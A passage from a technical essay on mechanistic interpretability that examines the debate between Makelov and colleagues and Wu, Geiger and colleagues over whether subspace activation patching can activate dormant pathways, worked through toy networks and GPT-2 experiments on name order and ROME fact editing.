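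The match is exact because the output weight is 2. The patch passes on only half of the difference in the first unit, and the weight doubles that half back to the full difference. With a weight of 1 the output would be 3, and with a weight of 3 it would be 7. In a trained model, one can search for a direction whose influence happens to be about right.

The network never produces the state $(3, 2, 1)$ or $(1, 0, 5)$ on its own, because its first and third units are always equal. We therefore can't tell the two patches apart just by checking whether they create a state that the network never produces.

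### Removing the disconnected part

Makelov and colleagues propose a test for directions in an MLP layer. They split the direction into $v = n + r$, where $n$ is its projection onto the null space of $W_{out}$ and $r$ is the rest. They then patch along $r$ alone and compare the effect with that of the original patch.

To see why this could work, write $\Delta = h_s - h_b$. Since $W_{out}n = 0$, the original patch changes the layer's output by

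$$(n^\top\Delta + r^\top\Delta)\,W_{out}r$$

The disconnected part $n$ can't influence the output directly, but it helps determine how far the patch moves the state along $r$. If $r$ is dormant, $r^\top\Delta$ is close to zero and nearly all of that movement comes from $n$, so removing $n$ should remove most of the effect. If the patch works just as well without $n$, that is evidence against a dormant pathway.

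As a second check, they compare how widely ordinary states vary along $n$ and along $r$. States should vary much less along a dormant part. Neither check has a fixed threshold, so intermediate results need interpretation. The hypothesis in the ICLR version of the paper, for example, is that removing the disconnected part will "significantly" diminish the effect.

### The reply and its calculation

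In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)’s “Interpretability Illusion” Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the algebra but reject the conclusion. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, also co-authored the ICLR version of the paper they were replying to.

The reply applies the test to the third unit of the toy network, which both sides agree carries the signal. This unit's direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, also has a disconnected part. The output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, so any direction perpendicular to them has no influence. The split is

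$$(0, 0, 1) = (0, -0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)$$

where the first vector on the right is disconnected. When Wu and colleagues patch from 5 into 1 along the remaining part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8. The full patch raises it by 4, so just 20% of the effect survives. By this standard, they argue, the test would reject the very direction that Makelov and colleagues consider correct.

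However, the calculation leaves the remaining part at its shortened length of about 0.45. A subspace patch needs a direction of length one to copy the source state's full value along that direction. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the vector, and say in a footnote that this would make the gap even larger.

Working through the footnote's numbers gives a different result, though this calculation is not from either paper. Scaled to unit length, the remaining part is $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$. The two states differ by $4/\sqrt{5}$ along it, and moving the state by that amount raises the output by 4, to 5, which closes the gap.

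The same check on the mixed direction gives the second row of this table.

| Direction | Full patch | Without disconnected part, shortened | Without disconnected part, length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

If we leave the vectors shortened, the mixed direction keeps 40% of its effect and the third unit only 20%, so the wrong direction scores higher. If we rescale them, the test can't distinguish them, because they become the same vector. The output is a single number, so only one direction in the hidden layer influences it, and every direction with any influence becomes $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$ once we remove its disconnected part and rescale it. Even the second unit, which has no effect when patched, gives an output of 5 after these two steps.

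The toy network therefore can't show that the test works, but the reply's calculation doesn't show that the rescaled test fails. A small change makes the network more like a transformer. Suppose the patched layer has only the first two units, with state $(x, 0)$ and output weights $(0, 2)$, while the signal $x$ bypasses the layer and is added to the output. Patching from the run with $x = 5$ into the run with $x = 1$ along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives the state $(3, 2)$ and an output of $4 + 1 = 5$, as before. Removing the disconnected part of the direction now leaves $(0, 1)$. Both runs have the value 0 along this direction, so the output stays at 1, as it does when the whole layer is patched.

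In this version, the test correctly detects the dormant pathway. The numbers in the network are unchanged, and the only difference is that the site we patch no longer includes the unit carrying the signal. Makelov and colleagues have this situation in mind for MLP layers that play no part in a task.

The rescaled test also treats some real signals more fairly than the reply's 20% suggests. Suppose two runs differ by $\delta v$, so that they differ only along the direction we want to test. The full patch changes the layer's output by $\delta W_{out}r$. Patching along $r$ at unit length gives

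$$\left(\frac{r^\top \delta v}{|r|}\right) W_{out}\frac{r}{|r|} = \delta\,W_{out}r$$

since $r^\top v = |r|^2$. The effect is exactly the same, however large the disconnected part is. When the runs also differ in other ways, the results can diverge, so a moderate drop is not clear evidence of a dormant pathway.

### An artifact or a fact about representations

The reply's broader argument does not depend on the 20%. A network's inputs produce only a limited set of states, which in the toy network is the line through $(1, 0, 1)$. The states on this line vary partly in directions that the output ignores, and there is no general reason to expect training to prevent that. A real variable will therefore often have a disconnected part. Wu and colleagues also note that this happens with ordinary patches of single neurons, such as the third unit in the toy network.

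They agree that the situation Makelov and colleagues describe in MLP layers will be common. But they call it "a simple fact about the geometry of representations" and would treat a well-supported example as evidence of hidden causal structure in the model.

To illustrate this, they rotate the first two units of the toy network by 45 degrees. The new axes are $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(-1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, and the third unit stays as it was. The contributions of the three units to the output are now

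$$x - x + x = x$$

The network is the same, but it now appears to copy the input along two positive routes and one negative route. In a normal run, the negative route cancels one of the positive ones. Patching the first rotated unit from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 gives $5 - 1 + 1 = 5$, and patching the third gives $1 - 1 + 5 = 5$. On this view, the mixed direction represents the input just as the third unit does.

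However, patching the second rotated unit gives $1 - 5 + 1 = -3$. This result counts against the claim that the first rotated unit stores the input and the others don't matter. Wu and colleagues mention testing more of the hidden units as a way to distinguish rival accounts, although they expect several accounts to fit complex models equally well.

Makelov and colleagues had already described another rotation, for which this kind of check doesn't help. Its three axes reverse the roles completely:

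| New axis | Value for input $x$ | Output weight | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | $0.71x$ | 1.41 | Carries the signal |
| $(-1, 1, -2)/\sqrt{6}$ | $-1.22x$ | 0 | Disconnected |
| $(-1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$ | 0 | 1.73 | Dormant |

The mixed direction now carries the signal by itself, since $0.71x \times 1.41 = x$. The original third unit is now a mixture of the disconnected and dormant axes, with weights of −0.82 and 0.58. Someone who started from this description would conclude that patching the third unit activates a dormant pathway.

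So nothing inside the toy network determines which direction is the real one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this and say they used the labels only for exposition.

### Heads and layers as boundaries

Makelov and colleagues answer that a trained transformer has more structure than the toy network. In the transformer, the real signal passes from one set of attention heads to another through the residual stream, while the disconnected and dormant directions lie inside an MLP layer. A rotation that swapped the roles of the signal and these directions would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of other components. They consider the boundaries between heads and MLP layers meaningful because researchers have found that these components do different kinds of work. Attention heads dominate in tasks such as copying a name from the prompt, while MLP layers appear to matter more for recalling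 facts and common word pairs.

This is a reasonable but unproven assumption. Subspace patching already mixes thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so anyone who accepts the assumption has to explain why mixing is acceptable within a layer but not between components. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a true mechanistic explanation is hard to define and that explanations based on whole components don't automatically take precedence over those based on subspaces.

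They also consider an interpretation close to the reply's, in which the MLP layer contains two real signals about name order that normally cancel. The sum and the difference of the disconnected and dormant directions form such a pair. Patching along only one of them stops the cancellation and reveals that signal's effect, which patching the whole layer could never do. Cancellation does occur in language models, for example between heads 10.0 and 10.7 on the name task.

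Makelov and colleagues nevertheless think this interpretation is less likely, for three reasons. Strong signals that cancel almost exactly should be uncommon. Most circuits that researchers have studied use only a few components, so it would be surprising if every MLP layer between two communicating heads took part in the task. The third reason, which seems the most convincing, is that the direction would exist with almost any weights in the layer. Finding it is therefore weak evidence about what this layer learned, even if we follow the reply and call the direction a fact about representations.

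The disagreement is partly about what an explanation should do. The reply judges a hypothesis by whether it predicts the model's behaviour under a chosen set of interventions. By that standard, several different accounts of one network can be correct, and a successful patch supports the account that predicted it. Makelov and colleagues want to know which pathway produces the behaviour in an ordinary run. A patch through a dormant pathway can therefore be useful for controlling the output but still point to the wrong pathway.

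Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for a direction in the residual stream instead of inside an MLP layer, and checking what writes to that direction and what reads from it. Later layers receive all their information from a token position through the residual stream there, so no signal can bypass the patch at that position. If the later layers rely on a variable at that position, the search can find the direction that carries it.

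This makes a dormant pathway less likely but doesn't rule one out. In the original toy network, the hidden layer is also the only route from input to output, and patching the mixed direction still works as well as patching the third unit.

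## Dormant pathways in GPT-2: name order and stored facts

Makelov and colleagues looked for a dormant pathway on the name task in MLP layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this layer, so a direction there that appeared to carry name order would be suspect.

### Two learned directions

They used DAS to train two directions to carry name order, both at the last token of the prompt. One is in the hidden activations of MLP layer 8, and the other is in the residual stream after layer 8. In half of the training pairs, both prompts used the same two names. In the other half, all four names were different, which should make a direction less likely to copy a particular name. The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template that did not occur in training.

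In this test, the source prompt swapped the two names in the first clause, so a successful patch gives the wrong name the higher logit. The table shows how much the logit difference fell as a share of its value in the base run, which averages about 3.3. The last column gives the share of patches that flipped the model's answer to the wrong name.

| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
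|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only its disconnected part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Copying the whole MLP layer's activations slightly increased the model's preference for the right name, but copying only one direction within them reduced that preference by almost half. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of that direction, its effect fell by 71%. In the same test, the effect of the learned residual direction fell by only 9%.

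Other measurements fit the dormant-pathway account. The disconnected part of the MLP direction has a length of about 0.65 and the rest about 0.75, close to the equal mixture (0.71 each) that gives the strongest effect. Activations from the two name orders separate much more clearly along the disconnected part than along the rest. Makelov and colleagues also measured how much the MLP layer writes along the direction in the residual stream that most affects the name movers' attention. This amount depended only weakly on name order in ordinary runs, but the patch made the dependence strong and reversed it.

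The 13.5% that survives shows that the remaining part is not perfectly dormant. It varies a little with name order and affects the model's output. But if the layer passed on name order through it, patching the whole layer should also shift the output towards the wrong name, unless something else in the layer cancels the effect.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues object to comparing how activations spread along the two parts. They point out that activations can correlate strongly with a concept but have little causal effect on the output. The disconnected part of this direction is an example. The patches are therefore the main evidence for a dormant pathway, and the spread of the activations is supporting evidence.

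### What counts as disconnected in the residual stream

For an MLP layer, the disconnected part is exactly the null space of $W_{out}$. Makelov and colleagues found no such space in the residual stream after layer 8, because every direction there feeds into the queries of at least one later head.

Makelov and colleagues therefore used the queries of the three name movers, which together read a subspace of 3 × 64 = 192 dimensions. They treated the other 576 of the 768 dimensions as disconnected. This is three quarters of the total, the same share as in the MLP layer, so the two tests are comparable in that respect.

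The label "disconnected" is only approximate. Patching along the "disconnected" part of the residual direction still lowered the logit difference by 13.9%, whereas the same patch in the MLP layer had no effect. Other heads, such as the backup name movers, presumably read that part.

The learned residual direction has 91% of its length inside the 192 dimensions, compared with about half for a random direction. This length alone doesn't rule out a dormant pathway. A direction with 91% of its length in one part has about 41% in the other, and by the formula for mixed directions, such a mixture could still produce about three quarters of the largest possible illusory effect. The patch keeps working after the removal, which is better evidence against a dormant pathway.

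Makelov and colleagues added several checks that don't depend on splitting the direction:

- They computed a second direction without DAS, by taking the gradient of the difference between the name movers' attention scores on the two names and averaging it over many prompts. It has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the learned direction, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. Patching along it lowered the logit difference by 111.5%.
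- Ordinary activations from the two name orders separate clearly along both directions.
- They measured how much each head and MLP layer writes along the learned direction. Only for the S-inhibition heads did this amount depend on name order.
- They looked at passages of web text where the direction had especially high or low values, and found that removing it changed the name movers' attention there too. These are representative examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

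The third check separates the two learned directions best. Patching the MLP direction makes the layer 8 MLP write along nearly the same residual direction that the S-inhibition heads use for their signal in ordinary runs. The patch therefore sends a real signal from a component that normally has no part in sending it.

Patching the learned residual direction lowers the logit difference by more than patching the whole residual state does, 140.7% against 123.6%. Copying name order alone should not have a larger effect than copying everything, unless other parts of the source state counteract it. DAS training may contribute to the excess, because the loss keeps rewarding a larger change in the logit difference even after the patch has matched the effect of the whole state. The evidence that this direction carries name order is good, but the size of the patch's effect may overstate how much the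 signal affects the output in an ordinary run.

### Is 4.2% a failure?

Wu and colleagues judge the MLP result by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The patch worked 4.2% of the time, in a model that solves the task about 91.6% of the time. In their own work on Alpaca, they got scores of around 85% even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. They therefore interpret 4% as "a failure to find any relevant structure", which would mean there is no illusion to explain.

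They also criticise scoring a patch by the relative fall in logit difference. Suppose a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the wrong one 0.495. A patch that lowers the right name's probability to 0.5025 halves the logit difference, so it scores about 50% even though the model's behaviour hardly changes.

GPT-2 small is far from the situation in that example, although the example is correct. A logit difference of 3.3 makes the right name about 27 times as likely as the wrong one. After the difference falls by 46.7%, the right name is still about 6 times as likely. The answer usually stays the same because the original difference was so large.

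Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because circuits usually spread a signal over several components. Four heads write the name-order signal and three heads mainly read it, so changing one component often won't flip the answer. If changing each of three components removed 46.7% of the logit difference, and the effects added up, changing all three would remove 140% and flip the answer.

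The reply's own experiments give this argument some support. Wu and colleagues learned a direction in each attention head of layer 8 separately, and every head scored 0%, including head 8.6, an S-inhibition head. With head 8.10 added, the score was still below 20%, and it reached about 48% for the layer's combined attention output. Yet Wang and colleagues showed by patching that the S-inhibition heads together can reverse the model's preference. We would therefore expect an IIA near zero from a component that carries a small share of the signal as well as from one that carries none.

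Otherwise the reruns match the original numbers. A single direction in the residual stream at the last token scored 11% after layer 7, 70% after layer 8 and about 45% after layer 9. The highest score in the MLP's hidden activations was 4%, also in layer 8. Wu and colleagues conclude that the MLP activations contain hardly any information about name order.

This conclusion goes too far if "contain" means that name order can be read from the activations, because Makelov and colleagues showed that name order separates clearly along the disconnected part. The conclusion is fair if "contain" means that the layer passes name order on to the rest of the model, but they agree with that. Both sides think the layer does little for the task, but they disagree about whether a patch that removes 46.7% of the logit difference could mislead someone who didn't already know the layer's role was small.

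It probably could if that person used the logit difference, as many patching studies do, and had no whole-layer patch for comparison. Someone who used IIA would discard the direction, but the same reasoning would also exclude head 8.6.

### Subspaces with 100 dimensions

Makelov and colleagues repeated the search with 100 dimensions at each site, in case the variable occupied a subspace larger than one direction. The effect in the MLP layer rose from 46.7% to 62%, and the share of flipped answers from 4.2% to 13%. In the residual stream, the effect reached 190%, exceeding the effect of patching the whole state by even more than it had with one direction.

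To test these subspaces, they split each of the 100 basis vectors into its disconnected part and the rest, then patched the 200-dimensional subspace spanned by these parts. The larger patch copies more of the source state, so it should work better if the original subspace held a real signal. If the original subspace relied on a dormant pathway, the larger patch should work less well, just as patching the whole plane of a disconnected and a dormant direction has no effect.

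| Site | 100 learned dimensions | After splitting into 200 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layer 8 | 62% | 17% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 190% | 200% |

For the residual stream, they used only the queries of name mover 9.9 to define the disconnected part. The share of flipped answers fell from 13% to 2% in the MLP layer, but only from 89% to 86% in the residual stream.

In a related experiment, Wu and colleagues used Boundless DAS and reached an IIA of 61% in the residual stream but at most about 1% in the MLP activations. One possible reason is that they started the search with half of all the dimensions. A subspace that large may contain both the disconnected and the dormant directions, in which case a patch can't use one to activate the other.

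### Changing facts in GPT-2 XL

The second experiment is about stored facts. GPT-2 XL completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Makelov and colleagues copied one direction of an MLP layer's hidden activations from the last token of "Colosseum" to the last token of "Eiffel Tower" and checked whether the answer changed to "Rome".

They took facts from the first 1,000 entries of CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues used for fact editing, and kept those that the model recalled correctly. They drew 40 pairs from these facts, five for each of eight relations. For every pair, they learned a direction in MLP layers throughout the model.

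Patching along these directions often changed the answer, but patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect on the logit difference between the two answers. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated its effect. The pattern is clearer here than on the name task, where 13.5% remained.

In the conference version of their paper, Makelov and colleagues help explain this result by comparing the difference between the two subjects' activations with each part of the learned direction. The cosine similarity was about 0.9 for the disconnected part and about 0.4 for the rest. So the disconnected part mostly reflects which landmark the prompt mentions, and the other part pushes the model towards the new answer.

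Wu and colleagues reject the design of this experiment because the researchers derived each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source prompt's answer, and it probably wouldn't work for any other pair. Wu and colleagues would train on many examples and test on new ones.

This is a strong objection to treating the experiment as a test of DAS as its inventors use it. The search adjusts 6,400 numbers, one for each neuron in an MLP layer of GPT-2 XL, to fit only one pair. The name-order experiment doesn't have this weakness, because its test used new names and a new template.

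The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that patching one direction at a layer can change a fact without showing that the layer stores it, because that claim only requires such directions to exist. Makelov and colleagues also tested how much a small training set matters on the name task, by training directions on one template with only two names. These directions did much better on the training sentences than on the full test set. They had a small effect even in layers where directions trained on the full dataset had none. Overfitting alone therefore doesn't seem to produce a strong direction in every layer on that task.

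### From a patch to a change in the weights

The fact experiment matters beyond patching because of its connection to ROME (rank-one model editing), the method that Meng and colleagues developed for changing facts in a model's weights. ROME replaces the output matrix of one MLP layer with

$$W'_{out} = W_{out} + ab^\top$$

For a hidden activation $x$, the edited layer adds $(b^\top x)\,a$ to its normal output. The vector $b$ detects the subject, and $a$ is what the layer adds when the subject is detected. ROME first finds an output that would make the model give the new answer. It then chooses $a$ and $b$ so that the layer produces this output for the subject and changes as little as possible for other inputs.

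A patch along a direction $v$ has nearly the same form. If $x_s$ is the source activation, the patch changes the layer's output by

$$\big(v^\top(x_s - x)\big)\,W_{out}v$$

Both interventions add a multiple of one fixed vector, and the hidden activation determines the multiple. Makelov and colleagues use this similarity to reason from each intervention to the other.

To turn a patch into an edit, we set $a$ to the change that the patch makes in the layer's output and choose any $b$ with $b^\top x_b = 1$, where $x_b$ is the base activation. The edit then adds exactly $a$ at the patched token. It also affects every other token, because a change in the weights is permanent, so the rest of the computation could differ. When Makelov and colleagues tried this with their fact patches, the edits and the patches had similar success rates and effects on the logit difference.

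Going from an edit to a patch is harder because $v$ must have length one, which limits how strongly a patch can push. ROME's vectors have no such limit. Makelov and colleagues therefore used a relative of the subspace patch that replaces $x$ with

$$x - (v^\top x)\,v$$

and allows $v$ to have any length. If $v$ had length one, this would be a patch with a source value of zero. The best match for a given edit has the form

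$$v = \alpha\,W_{out}^+a + u, \qquad W_{out}u = 0$$

Here $W_{out}^+a$ is the shortest hidden vector that makes the layer write $a$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The vector $u$ is disconnected, so changing it doesn't affect what the layer writes. The procedure sets $u$ so that $v^\top x$ responds to the subject the same way as ROME's $b^\top x$.

For example, suppose a layer has two hidden units with output weights $(0, 2)$, and its output is a single number that pushes the model towards "Rome". The hidden state is $(1, 0)$ for the Eiffel Tower and $(0, 0)$ for every other subject. The layer then outputs 0 for all subjects, so it supplies no fact about any of them.

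An edit with $a = 5$ and $b = (1, 0)$ changes the weights to $(5, 2)$. The layer now writes 5 for the Eiffel Tower and still writes 0 for everything else. The intervention with $v = (-1, 2.5)$ does the same without touching the weights:

| | Hidden state for the Eiffel Tower | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Original layer | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Edited weights | (1, 0) | 5 |
| Intervention with $v = (-1, 2.5)$ | (0, 2.5) | 5 |
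| The same, without its disconnected part: $v = (0, 2.5)$ | (1, 0) | 0 |

The first entry of $v$ is disconnected in the original layer and detects the Eiffel Tower, while the second is dormant and writes the new answer. Without the first entry, the intervention no longer depends on the subject and has no effect.

The same thing happened in GPT-2 XL. In layers 20 to 35, the one-direction interventions closely matched the ROME edits on several measures, including the rise in the new answer's probability and the overall change in the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues scored the rise in probability on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model became certain of the new answer. When they removed the disconnected part, every score fell below 0.001.

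### Why an edit can work in the wrong layer

Meng and colleagues used their causal tracing results to choose which layer to edit. According to Makelov and colleagues, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that ROME also works in layers where the fact is supposedly not stored.

The toy layer shows how this is possible. A successful edit needs hidden activations that identify the subject and an output matrix that can be changed to write the new answer. The layer need not have supplied the old answer. Many layers can meet these conditions, because they all read from the residual stream, which carries information about the subject.

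An edit can activate a dormant pathway and still succeed, since the purpose of editing is to change the model. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the layer stored the fact. The reverse inference also fails, because even if tracing correctly found where the model retrieves a fact, other layers could still be good places to overwrite it.

This explains how Hase and colleagues' result can occur, but it doesn't show that every edit outside the traced layers works this way. The close match covers 16 of the model's 48 layers. Makelov and colleagues also evaluated the edits only by the probability of the new answer and the overall change to the layer. They didn't check whether related facts changed too, as they should if the edit had replaced one stored fact about the Eiffel Tower with another. Two edits could do equally well on the original prompt but differ in their effects on related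 facts.

### How common such directions are

The argument that misleading directions are common requires the MLP layer to have a dormant direction that can write the signal and a disconnected direction that varies with the signal.

The first holds if $W_{out}$ has full rank. But a full-rank matrix can still transmit some directions so weakly that writing certain vectors would take enormous activations. Makelov and colleagues therefore checked the 100 smallest singular values of $W_{out}$, which measure how strongly it transmits its weakest directions, in every layer of GPT-2 small. Nearly all were well above zero.

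The second condition requires the signal to survive the nonlinearity and remain visible in the null space of $W_{out}$. Makelov and colleagues compared the geometry of activations before and after the nonlinearity and projection onto this null space, using 250,000 samples per layer from ordinary web text. They took the difference within each of two pairs of activations and computed the dot product of the two differences, before and after these steps. In every layer except layer 0, the earlier dot product explained about 80% or more of the variation in the later one. They prove that if the two dot products were exactly proportional, any two groups that a plane separates before these steps would stay separable afterwards.

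Two further tests used random directions in the residual stream. In the first, a linear regression on the hidden activations predicted the residual stream's projection onto such a direction with an average $R^2$ of 0.71 on held-out data. In the second, a classifier was trained to tell whether a small vector along a random direction had been added or subtracted. Its accuracy was 87% when the vector was 1% as long as the residual stream vector and 99.6% when it was 10% as long. Both tests used all of the hidden activations, so only the comparison of dot products directly concerns the disconnected part.

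Makelov and colleagues tested both conditions together using an MLP layer with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were about as large as those of layer 8. They ran this layer alongside the real one because replacing the real layer could have made the model produce nonsense. They learned a direction in the random layer's activations, computed how much a patch along it changed that layer's output, and added this change to the real layer's output. This patch lowered the logit difference even more than the patch in the trained layer did.

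This is the strongest evidence that such directions depend on the layer's position in the model and not on what the layer learned. It also answers the objection that the real layer 8 may play a small part in the task, because the direction would be available whether or not it did.

The general claim about prevalence remains less certain than this one case, and the conference version says its authors "do not prove this". The argument shows that suitable directions should exist, but patching along them could have a much smaller effect than it does on the name task. The effect depends on how far the activations differ along the disconnected direction and on how strongly later components respond to the dormant one.

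The experiments also used two GPT-2 models released in 2019, and the reply's rerun of the name task used the smaller one. The measurements of how GPT-2's nonlinearity preserves a signal may not apply to the gated MLPs of newer models such as Llama and Qwen.

On the name task, searching in the residual stream worked well, as advised. DAS found a direction there that passed the removal test, resembled one computed from the name movers' attention, and received its signal from the expected heads. But most of these checks relied on a circuit that Wang and colleagues had already worked out. Makelov and colleagues needed to know which heads read the signal to define a disconnected part, because the later heads together read the entire residual stream. On a task with no known circuit, a researcher can still search in the residual stream and measure which components write along the learned direction,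 but would have to find the components that read it before repeating the removal test.
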